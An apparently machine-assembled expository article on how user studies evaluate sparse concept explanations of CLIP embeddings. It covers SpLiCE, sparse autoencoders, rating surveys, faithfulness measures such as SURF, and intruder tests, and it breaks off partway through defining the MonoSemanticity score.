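# User studies of sparse concept explanations for vision-language model embeddings

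## Sparse concept lists and the questions a user study can answer

In user studies of sparse concept explanations, people read a short list of concepts that a mathematical method has extracted from a vision-language model, then rate the list, name its concepts, or use it to make predictions or decisions. Vision-language models learn from images and texts together. The one studied is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021; SigLIP is a later model of the same kind. These models turn each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that other software uses to classify the image, find it in a search or feed it to a chat model. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so sparse decomposition methods rewrite them as a few weighted concepts, such as "beach", "dog" and "sunset". The people who build these methods usually call the result human-interpretable, and testing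 that claim requires human participants.

### CLIP embeddings

CLIP contains two networks, one for images and one for texts. Training adjusts both so that a photograph's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Both networks produce vectors with the same number of coordinates (512 in the widely used ViT-B/32 version), and closeness between vectors depends only on their direction. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) gives the usual convention of dividing each embedding by its length, v = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, which places every image and text on a sphere of radius one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

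This arrangement lets CLIP classify images without any training on the classes. Researchers write a sentence for each class ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat"), embed the sentences, and pick the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. They call this zero-shot classification, and often use its accuracy to check how much information an embedding keeps after they alter it.

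Individual coordinates of an embedding, or neurons, are poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to several concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cellphones and rulers. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Decomposition methods therefore look for concepts in directions that combine many coordinates, and they assume that an image's embedding is roughly the sum of the directions for the things in the image.

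Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, tested that assumption with collages. They placed one image in the top left corner of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embedded the collage, and found the weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings that best approximated it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the even split expected if the embeddings simply add. The weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the collage's embedding, which is fairly high but leaves roughly two fifths of that embedding's squared length unaccounted for.

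### A fixed dictionary of words

Bhalla and colleagues built SpLiCE on this assumption. They took its concepts from the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public set of captioned images. They filtered out unsafe material and pruned the list until no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They kept 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, including "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party". CLIP's text network turns each entry into a vector, and the 15,000 vectors form the columns of a matrix C.

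Text vectors cannot rebuild an image vector directly, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the sphere. In MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions, the average cosine is about 0.3 between two images or two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. SpLiCE closes this modality gap by mean-centring. It subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average concept embedding from each concept, then rescales everything to length one. All three average cosines are then zero. Finally, SpLiCE adds the image average back to return the rebuilt vector to the region of CLIP's image embeddings.

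The weights cannot be negative. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a negative concept rarely means anything to a reader ("tiger", unlike "day", has no opposite). They also found that CLIP does not give antonyms opposite embeddings. The average cosine for 71 pairs of antonyms was 0.14 after centring, whereas exact opposites would give −1. A concept and its negation with "not" had a cosine of 0.61.

With z for the centred image embedding and w for the list of weights, SpLiCE solves

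min ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight wᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum of concepts and the embedding. The second is the sum of the weights times a penalty λ, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues set λ to about 0.2 to 0.3 on most datasets, which left between 5 and 20 concepts per image.

A small case shows what the penalty does. Suppose that the concept vectors were orthonormal, meaning of length one and all at right angles to each other. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each concept: minimise wᵢ² − 2wᵢ(cᵢ·z) + 2λwᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero gives wᵢ = cᵢ·z − λ, and since weights cannot be negative, the solution is

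wᵢ = max(cᵢ·z − λ, 0).

If a photograph's embedding has cosines of 0.60, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10 with "beach", "dog", "sunset" and "umbrella", and λ is 0.25, the weights are 0.35, 0.10, 0 and 0. The reader sees only "beach" and "dog", although the embedding's cosine with "sunset" is also positive. The weight of "beach" is 3.5 times that of "dog", but its cosine is only 1.7 times as large. The weighted sum of the two concepts has a cosine of 0.67 with the embedding, and the best possible combination of all four would reach only 0.73.

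Real dictionaries are not orthonormal. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 directions at right angles, and SpLiCE uses 15,000 concepts, many of them near-synonyms. The weight of each concept therefore depends on the others in the dictionary. If the example also included "seaside", with a cosine of 0.50 to the photograph and 0.80 to "beach" (and at right angles to the rest), "seaside" would get a weight of 0.25 on its own. Alongside "beach" it gets zero, because "beach" already accounts for most of what "seaside" could contribute, while "dog", with a much lower cosine to the photograph, stays on the list. So a word's absence is weak evidence that the embedding lacks the concept, because a reader can't tell whether the word was left out only because a similar one is on the list.

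### A dictionary learned from data

The other route to a concept list starts without words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its own dictionary from a large number of embeddings. In the simplest version that Pach and colleagues describe, an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D, with a shared offset b, compute

φ(v) = ReLU(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dφ(v) + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁, the same bargain between accuracy and brevity that SpLiCE strikes, except that here the dictionary D is itself free to change. The number of entries, called features, is the embedding's length times an expansion factor: a factor of 8 on 512 coordinates gives 4,096 features. Pach and colleagues trained versions with factors from 1 to 64 and set the number of active features to 20. Once training ends, decomposing a new image takes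 one pass through the encoder, whereas SpLiCE solves a fresh optimisation for every image.

A learned feature is a direction without a name. People usually interpret it by looking at the images that activate it most, having a language model describe those images, or finding the nearest word in a vocabulary. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) treats this labelling as a separate interpretation step, which a fixed dictionary of words does not need. Labelling can go wrong even when the earlier steps are sound. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) warn of labels that are too broad or too simple.

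Learned dictionaries are also unstable. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or random starting values can produce very different features with similar reconstruction error. This is awkward for a user study because participants judge the features of only one training run, and a second run might have produced different ones.

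Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are an older, related method that studies often use for comparison. A CBM scores an image on a set of named concepts, then predicts the image's class from those scores alone. In the original form, people label the concepts in the training images; in later forms, a language model proposes the concepts or an SAE supplies them. Rocchi and colleagues show that CBMs and SAEs have the same geometry, a set of directions combined with non-negative coefficients, but choose the directions differently. The practical difference for a reader is that a CBM's concepts explain a prediction on a specific task, such as telling bird species apart, while a SpLiCE list describes an embedding without reference to a particular task.

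### How much of the embedding a list leaves out

Bhalla and colleagues replaced the original embedding with the rebuilt vector Cw, after adding back the mean, and most of the zero-shot accuracy remained. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, accuracy went from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object) and from 0.67 to 0.66 on the scene collection SUN397, and stayed at 0.96 on STL10. The largest drop among the datasets tested at this length was on VOC 2007, from 0.92 to 0.83. With 512 concepts per image, which is far too many for a person to read, SpLiCE exactly matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

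The rebuilt vectors preserved the embedding's direction much less well. As a control, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the 15,000 word vectors with 15,000 random ones. The random dictionary did far worse at classification, yet its rebuilt vectors often had as high a cosine similarity to the original embeddings as those built from words. This similarity is a low standard to meet, because an optimiser can always find a few among 15,000 random directions that point partly toward the embedding.

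Bhalla and colleagues explain that CLIP encodes both the meaning of an image and non-semantic "noise", such as camera orientation or lighting, and that a dictionary of words can capture only the meaning. On this account, classification survives because it needs the meaning. The explanation fits the pattern, but I would not attribute all of the loss to noise. Many ImageNet classes are animals that one or two common words cannot describe, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary. The original dictionary had therefore also lost some of the meaning, because it lacked the words for it.

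Other groups have measured larger losses. When Peirone and colleagues ran SpLiCE on CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.9% with the original embeddings to 42.9%, and accuracy at picking the right caption for a Flickr30k photograph fell from 67.2% to 36.4%. In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) used the larger ViT-L/14 and 500 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.48, and the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with the originals. Both groups were presenting rival methods and had no particular reason to tune SpLiCE, and ImageNet is hard for a dictionary of common words because it includes many animal species. Still, the claim that SpLiCE keeps most of the accuracy holds better for broad categories than for fine ones.

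Closer reconstruction doesn't always give a better list, either. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes directions in CLIP's weights into words and compares several ways of choosing the words. A standard algorithm that reconstructed the directions well often picked disjointed sets of concepts, even when limited to five. Some directions also seemed to carry information that matches no nameable concept. A list can therefore be easy to read and still omit much of the embedding, and readers can't tell from the list how much is missing.

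### What a study can ask

Suppose a participant sees the beach photograph beside the list "beach, dog". The simplest question is whether the list looks right. The answer measures plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. It gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. The generator's output will sound sensible but need not reflect how the model made those decisions. An image tagger that never used CLIP could likewise produce "beach, dog" and be rated fully plausible.

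Participants can also give a low rating to a list that describes the model correctly. For ImageNet's kimono class, SpLiCE lists "doll" among the top seven concepts, although every image in the class shows a real person. A participant who judges the list against the photograph will mark "doll" as a mistake. Bhalla and colleagues attribute it to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. If they are right, the list is accurate about the model despite the low rating.

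Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Even so, ratings have some use. SpLiCE computes its list from the embedding, so a list that matches the photograph is some evidence that the embedding holds those concepts. The match doesn't show what the list left out or which concepts affect a prediction.

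Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, often without participants, for example by deleting a concept and seeing what changes. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in portraits of celebrities, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Gordon and colleagues found a weaker effect for SpLiCE on ImageNet. Deleting the concept that matched an image's class lowered a classifier's probability for that class by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.87 for their own method. Perhaps words with similar meanings carried the same information, as "seaside" would if "beach" were deleted.

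A learned dictionary raises two earlier questions, whether each feature means one thing and whether its name is right. Participants can judge the first from the images that activate the feature, without any label. A feature may respond only to parrots and still carry the label "bird", or respond to a jumble of images that no label fits. A fixed dictionary only partly avoids the naming problem. SpLiCE gives "benefit" as the fifth most common concept for ImageNet's face powder class because Benefit is a cosmetics brand whose products appear in the pictures. The word correctly labels what CLIP matched, but most readers will misunderstand it.

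A more demanding test is simulatability, which measures how well a person can predict a model's output from its explanation. In zero-shot classification, a concept's contribution to the choice between class A and class B is its weight times the difference between its cosine similarities with the two class sentences, apart from a scaling factor common to all concepts. If "beach" has the largest weight on the list but is equally close to "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a wolf", it has no influence on the choice between them. A concept list shows the weights but not the differences in similarity, so participants have to guess those differences from general knowledge.

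Finally, a study can test whether the explanation improves a decision, such as whether to accept the model's label or overrule it. Being able to predict a model's output doesn't mean being able to tell when it is wrong. A person might learn from a concept list why CLIP will label an image "wolf" and still be no better at judging whether the animal is a wolf.

### Three levels of evaluation

Studies also differ in who takes part and how closely the task resembles real use. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) used these differences to sort evaluations into three levels, and later work has largely kept their terms.

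Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the task it is meant to support. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of a diagnostic aid, in which doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. Such experiments are expensive and the right participants are hard to find. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin et al., 2018) gives this as the main reason for using the next level down.

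Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that people without special training can do it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three typical designs. In a binary forced choice, the participant sees two explanations and picks the better one, which may test only plausibility. The other two designs test simulatability. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and says how the input would have to change to produce a different one.

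Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of concepts on the list, instead of human participants. It suits methods that are still in development and cases where experiments with people would raise ethical problems. However, researchers must show that the measure tracks what people can do, and Doshi-Velez and Kim left finding good proxies as an open problem.

Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. Bhalla and colleagues claim that SpLiCE's lists are interpretable to humans and suggest that the lists could help people audit datasets and correct models. Most of their evidence is functionally grounded: accuracy, cosine similarity, and a distance between the listed concepts and the words of human captions. Their one experiment with participants is a human-grounded survey in which users rated SpLiCE's lists beside those of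 two other methods.

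## Surveys that ask people to rate or compare concept lists

The quickest way to involve people is to show them an image with its concept list and ask for a rating. The papers on SpLiCE and PCBM-ReD, a later method that also decomposes CLIP embeddings, both did this and report that participants preferred the new method's lists to those of older methods. Such ratings are good evidence that people find the words readable and apt for the image. But because participants never see how the model uses the concepts, the ratings reveal little about whether it relied on them.

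### The SpLiCE survey

Bhalla and colleagues randomly chose twenty ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly. They showed each image with explanations from two methods, cut to the six most important concepts. Participants evaluated and compared the explanations on Likert scales from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the model's prediction, and informativeness. The design follows a study that Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) ran to evaluate their method, Label-Free CBM.

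Label-Free CBM was also one of the two methods compared with SpLiCE. It takes its concepts from a language model's answers about each class. The other method, IP-OMP, rewrites CLIP embeddings as weighted sums of concepts, as SpLiCE does, but it uses concepts chosen for one classification task and allows negative weights.

In the text, Bhalla and colleagues report that users significantly preferred SpLiCE to both competitors for relevance to the image and for informativeness. They claim no significant advantage for relevance to the prediction. In the caption of their results chart, they are less careful and describe SpLiCE as ahead on all three. Both statements can be true if SpLiCE's lead on relevance to the prediction was small enough to be chance, but the caption alone gives too strong an impression of the result.

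The significance claims rest on a one-sample, two-sided t-test with a threshold of 0.01. A one-sample test compares an average with a fixed value. On a five-point comparison the natural value is 3, where a participant favours neither method, although the appendix does not spell this out. For n ratings with average m and standard deviation s, the test computes

t = (m − 3) / (s/√n),

and a t beyond about 2.6 in either direction passes the threshold when n is large. Suppose that s is 1.2. With 100 ratings, an average of 3.32 would pass, and with 1,000 ratings 3.10 would be enough. (Several ratings from one person count for less than the same number from different people, which makes the true bar higher.) A significant result can therefore mean a clear preference or a barely visible one. Bhalla and colleagues leave the average ratings to the chart and do not state in the text how many people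 took part, so the text alone does not settle which it was. They also asked participants nothing about themselves, and a machine learning researcher may read a concept list quite differently from a layperson.

The three methods also differ in vocabulary, in how they choose concepts and in whether weights can be negative, and any of these differences could have affected the ratings. One of SpLiCE's experiments suggests that negative weights matter. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed them, the concept lists were less similar to human captions, because negative concepts often name things absent from the image. If IP-OMP's lists contained such concepts, participants had good reason to call them irrelevant.

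The question about the prediction suits task-specific CBMs better than SpLiCE, which may be why SpLiCE had no significant lead there. Lists that explain nothing can also score well on this question. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) prints the lists that several methods produce for a photograph from ImageNet's "bridegroom" class. Label-Free CBM gives "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom", but "groom" is relevant to the prediction only because it repeats it. For their own method, De Santis and colleagues instructed the language model that names the concepts to avoid class names. SpLiCE draws on common caption words, which include many class names or parts of them, and its list for the curly-coated retriever contains "retriever dog". A participant can rate such a list as highly relevant without learning how CLIP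 recognised the animal.

### The PCBM-ReD survey

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, documented their survey more fully. Their method, PCBM-ReD, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings. A multimodal language model then describes the images that activate each feature most, and a second language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores each from 1 to 10 for usefulness in the classification task. PCBM-ReD keeps only concepts that score above 6 and selects a subset of these that reconstructs the embeddings well. It then rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of the selected concepts' text embeddings, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the result.

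For the survey, Gong and colleagues sampled images from ImageNet, Food-101, UCF-101 (human actions), CUB-200-2011 (birds) and Flower-102, which they thought people could judge with common knowledge. They again used only correct predictions. Volunteers saw the image, the predicted class and the top concepts (three in the sample survey). They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements: that the explanations are visually identifiable features, that they faithfully describe the image, and that a clear causal relationship links the explanation to the prediction.

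The survey compared the full method with a version that skips the scoring step and with LaBo, a CBM whose concepts come from a language model without access to the training images. Each volunteer answered thirty questions about ten images, with explanations from two of the three methods. Gong and colleagues circulated the survey internally and received 39 responses. That makes 390 rated explanations, or about 130 per method and 26 per method on each dataset if the random assignment was even.

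Gong and colleagues show the average scores in charts. They report that the full method outperformed both alternatives, with p < 0.05 for every pair of methods on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings and checks whether they tend to favor one method. They do not explain how they paired the ratings. Since each volunteer saw only two methods, about 13 of the 39 would have rated any given two methods.

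On Food-101, LaBo scored higher than PCBM-ReD. Gong and colleagues suggest that multimodal models have difficulty describing how a dish looks without naming it, whereas a language model can list its ingredients and cooking methods. This is plausible, but LaBo's concepts come from general knowledge about the class, not from the training images or CLIP's learned features. If volunteers can prefer these concepts to ones extracted from CLIP, concepts can get high ratings without coming from the model.

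The wording of the statements adds to the difficulty. "Faithfully" here means true to the image, not to the model, so a volunteer who agrees that "brightly colored plumage" faithfully describes a lorikeet is describing the bird. The statement about a causal relationship is more closely related to the model, but volunteers can't observe what caused the model's output. They can only judge whether the feature would be a good reason for a person to give the same answer.

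Gong and colleagues instruct the language model to give low scores to "shortcut" concepts, such as descriptions of an unrelated background, and they credit this scoring step with removing non-causal concepts. Ratings improve as a result, but classifiers do sometimes rely on backgrounds, and discovering this is one of the main reasons to want an explanation.

PCBM-ReD predicts only from the concepts that remain after filtering, but information about backgrounds has probably survived, spread over hundreds of concepts with other names. The filter would affect the classifier more if the method used few concepts. Its settings, however, give each image at least 650 non-zero weights, and the embeddings of the CLIP version it uses (ViT-L/14) have only 768 coordinates. With that many concepts, the weighted sum can rebuild almost the entire embedding. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 72.89%, against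 72.90% for the original embeddings.

With the same setting, volunteers judged three of at least 650 concepts that contributed to the prediction. De Santis and colleagues propose a measure of how much such a short list leaves out. They define a concept's contribution to a class as the size of its score multiplied by its weight in the final classifier. They then count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, and average this number over images and classes. If the result is 5, five concepts account for nearly all of a typical decision, and a participant who reads those five has read most of the explanation. De Santis and colleagues trained their own CBM to this standard on ImageNet and reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the unrestricted classifier. Short lists can therefore cover most of the decision, with accuracy about four percentage points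 lower.

### What participants can judge from the image

Asking participants how well a word fits a photograph doesn't test whether the word reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, by Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, makes the same criticism of automatic scores that compare an explanation with the original image. In its example, a classifier labels a picture "cat". An older method, Text-To-Concept, translates the classifier's features into CLIP's space and returns "cushions", because cushions dominate the picture. The paper's own method uses only the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and returns "whisker spots". A participant asked about relevance to the image could reasonably approve both.

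Asking about relevance to the prediction would resolve this case, since few people think that cushions make an animal a cat. But participants would judge relevance by common sense, which fails when the model has learned to use something a sensible person would not. SpLiCE finds "lilac flowers" among the main concepts for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and Bhalla and colleagues confirmed by inspection that nearly half of the validation images show purple flowers. A classifier could easily learn to treat the flowers as a sign of the butterfly. "Lilac flowers" would then be the most useful entry on the list, but participants would rate it as irrelevant to the prediction. Bhalla and colleagues recommend SpLiCE for finding such spurious correlations, and a survey that rewards lists for naming sensible reasons does not measure how well it finds them.

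De Santis and colleagues show more directly that a model's concepts can have good names that don't reveal how it works. They studied VLG-CBM, a concept bottleneck model that uses an object detector to label concepts in its training images. The original VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. The researchers replaced every concept name with a random one, such as "bird pizza", and trained the model to recognise bird species. As with the real names, it came close to the unrestricted classifier's accuracy of 76.7% while using only one or two concepts per prediction. A concept marked present only in images of one species works as a hidden label for that species, whatever its name. Participants would presumably approve of the real names and reject "bird pizza", although the two models make their predictions in much the same way.

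The problem largely came from tying concepts to classes. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names, and real names did slightly better when explanations were short. Random names still gave far higher accuracy than guessing. SpLiCE is less prone to this problem because it doesn't train its concepts on class labels, but its words can still mislead, as "benefit" did for face powder.

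Low ratings can also mislead. For one image of a melanoma, another concept bottleneck model (DN-CBM, which names SAE features by the nearest word in CLIP's text space) predicted the right class based on two concepts, "magnesium" and "ted". The contributions of all other concepts added up to roughly zero. This list is an accurate and nearly complete record of the classifier's arithmetic. Participants would give it the lowest rating, and they would be partly right, because the names don't indicate what the two features detect. But they would give the same rating to a list that misreported the arithmetic, so a low rating doesn't show whether the names are uninformative or the list is inaccurate.

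### The restriction to correct predictions

Both surveys showed only images that the models had classified correctly, plausibly to keep participants from marking down an explanation because the classifier got the label wrong. This restriction excludes a minority of cases, since PCBM-ReD classifies 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly.

When a prediction is correct, the label describes the image, so any concept list that describes the image tends to fit the label too. The questions about the image and about the prediction therefore measure nearly the same thing. They measure different things only when the model is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

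Yamauchi and colleagues give an example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a water snake "stick insect". Their method explains the label with "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". They take this to mean that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. If they are right, the explanation has identified the cause of the error, but a participant who compares the words with the photograph will find no antennae and give a low rating.

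De Santis and colleagues traced one of their model's errors to a single concept. The model labelled a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and when they set this concept to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class. A survey of how well explanations fit the image would count this explanation as a failure, even though it identified the cause of the error. A survey limited to correct predictions would leave it out. To include errors fairly, researchers would have to ask about something other than fit, such as whether the explanation helps the participant see what went wrong.

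### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful. They take little effort to collect; Gong and colleagues needed 30 answers from each of 39 volunteers. Asking people is also a direct way to learn whether they find "macro shot" or "multicomponent pigmented lesion" meaningful, which no formula can establish. And because every method produces a list of words, ratings let researchers compare methods whose internal scores have different units.

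Bhalla and colleagues use their survey mainly to compare SpLiCE's concept lists with those of the baselines. They argue that SpLiCE produces lists that are at least as readable, without training a classifier or collecting concepts for each class. Ratings are appropriate evidence for that claim, but the missing details make it hard to judge how large the advantage is.

Ratings also catch concepts that can't be seen in an image, which language models often propose. For a dataset of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the suggestions. The sample survey for PCBM-ReD includes a foxglove whose explanation mentions that the plant is "used in medicinal teas and tinctures". Volunteers can reject such a concept when they rate the statement about visually identifiable features. They don't need to know anything about the model to do this, because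 an image classifier can't detect a plant's uses if the picture doesn't show them.

Scores from the two surveys can't be compared with each other. Participants in the SpLiCE study saw six words or short phrases per method, while the PCBM-ReD sample shows three longer descriptions. The surveys also asked different questions and used different competing methods. Even within one study, a preference is only relative, so the preferred list may still be poor.

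### Approval compared with measured faithfulness

Ratings could still stand in for faithfulness, regardless of what participants can see, if people tended to approve of faithful explanations and reject unfaithful ones. To check whether they do, researchers need a separate measure of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja propose one called SURF in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They tested it on seven methods, including sparse autoencoders, that find concepts inside an image classifier without human labels.

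SURF asks how well a simple sum over the concepts reproduces the classifier's output. For class i, the sum is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the strength of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for the class. Kumar and Ahuja insist on a plain sum because it represents the calculation that a reader must do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. A more complicated formula might recover the right output from concepts that no reader could connect with it. They then compare the sum with the classifier's real output over all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The probability error is half the total of the absolute differences, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives "wolf" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

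They first tried the measure on explanations of known quality. An explanation built from the classifier's own final weights had an error of 0. When they kept its concepts but replaced the importances with random numbers, the error rose to 0.86. An older measure still gave the damaged explanation a perfect score because it ignores importances. A survey that shows only a list of words has the same problem. If someone shuffled SpLiCE's weights among the six displayed concepts, participants would see the same six words, at most in a different order.

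Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to the seven methods, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. On a task with about a hundred kinds of object, sparse autoencoders had the lowest probability error, at 0.20, while the other six methods ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. ICE, which splits a classifier's internal activity into parts, is the most telling case for user studies. Its error was 0.63, even though, according to Kumar and Ahuja, its developers had shown that its concepts were more interpretable than those of two alternative techniques.

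Checking only whether an explanation picks the same class as the classifier is evidently too easy a test. ICE's sum picks the same class for 98.9% of images, but the explanation with random importances also does so for 97.5%. This is a reason to use SURF's stricter standard, which penalises errors on every class, even though someone reading an explanation usually wants to know only why the winning class won.

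A more serious limit is that Kumar and Ahuja recruited no participants and tested ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP. Their results show that methods with appealing concepts can be unfaithful, which a survey of appeal alone would miss, but not that people approve of unfaithful lists. Together with the "bird pizza" experiment, these results are enough to reject approval as a substitute for faithfulness. Estimating how often the two diverge for CLIP concept lists would require collecting ratings and faithfulness scores for the same lists.

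Kumar and Ahuja urge researchers to publish SURF scores alongside their interpretability claims. This would be easy for SpLiCE, because researchers could compute class scores from only the six concepts that participants see and report how much these differ from CLIP's.

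## Tests of whether a feature's images belong together

Coherence is one of the easier properties of a feature to test, because people can tell whether a group of pictures has something in common, even though they can't tell from a list of words what a model relied on. Researchers show participants, who need no knowledge of the model, the images that activate the feature most, without naming the feature. Participants usually pick out the image that doesn't belong in a set, choose the more coherent of two sets, or say whether a single set is coherent.

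### Finding the intruder

The intruder test comes from text analysis. A topic model finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents. Researchers used to print a few sensible topics or just assert that their topics were meaningful. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) replaced this practice with the intruder test, which has a right answer.

The researchers drew a topic at random, took its five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that people would not pick it out merely because it was rare. They shuffled the six words and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs, which word did not belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", the words have little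 in common, so people tend to choose at random.

A topic's score is the share of workers who pick the intruder. Someone who guesses among six words is right one time in six, so the chance level is about 17%. Eight workers judged each set, which makes the score of a single topic coarse. If all eight guess independently, the probability that exactly k of them find the intruder is

P(k) = C(8, k) · (1/6)ᵏ · (5/6)⁸⁻ᵏ,

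where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of eight. Adding the probabilities for k = 4 and above gives about 3%. Among 100 meaningless topics, then, about three would reach a score of 50% or more by luck.

However, workers don't always guess independently. One topic from the *New York Times* contained political words and "taxis", and seven of eight workers (87.5%) chose "taxis" as the intruder. Since "taxis" belonged to the topic, at most one worker found the real intruder, so the topic scored below chance. A very low score can therefore come from a mostly coherent set with one misfit, whereas an incoherent set should score near chance, about 17%.

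Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model (CTM) usually predicted unseen text best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it ranked the words that occurred in a document 852nd on average, out of a vocabulary of about 15,000, while the simpler model LDA ranked them 930th. But CTM's topics did worst in the intruder test, and LDA's did best in most comparisons. Good prediction evidently did not guarantee topics that people could understand, just as closer reconstruction doesn't always give a better concept list.

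Chang and colleagues suggest that CTM may score low because its topics are correlated, which makes an intruder from a closely related topic hard to spot. If so, the scores partly reflect how the intruders were chosen. The same problem arises with images, since a wolf is much harder to spot than a teapot among photographs of dogs. Percentages from studies that choose intruders differently therefore aren't comparable.

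A second task in the same study is closer to a concept list. Workers read the title and first few sentences of a document and saw four topics, three that the model had assigned to the document and one intruder that it had not. They had to pick the intruder, which guessing would get right 25% of the time. The equivalent for SpLiCE would show a photograph with three concepts from the photograph's concept list and one concept with zero weight. Unlike a rating, this task has a right answer, but the intruder would have to be chosen carefully. For example, "seaside" would be a poor intruder on a list with "beach", because it would also fit the photograph and a participant who didn't pick it wouldn't be wrong.

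### From words to images

Researchers next used the test on word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector. To test one dimension, they list the words with the highest values on it and add an intruder. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell did this in 2012 with sparse, non-negative embeddings, and people found the intruder more often than with dense ones. SPINE, a 2018 method, trains a sparse autoencoder on existing word vectors, and people found the intruder more often with its vectors than with the original ones.

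Ghorbani and colleagues applied the test to images in 2019 to evaluate ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and groups the segments that a classifier represents similarly. Participants looked for the odd one out among six segments, so chance was again one in six. They almost always found it, about as often as with concepts that people had labelled by hand. This is strong evidence that ACE's groups look coherent. But when participants get nearly everything right, the test can't show whether another method's groups are better unless researchers make the intruders harder to spot.

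### The MonoSemanticity score

An intruder test needs several human answers for every feature, and a wide SAE on CLIP can have more than 60,000 features. Pach and colleagues therefore proposed an automatic measure in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and checked it with human participants. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly.

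The calculation uses a large set of images and a separate image encoder, normally DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. For each pair of images n and m, the encoder gives a cosine similarity sₙₘ. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, the pair gets the weight aₙaₘ, and the score is the weighted average

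MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

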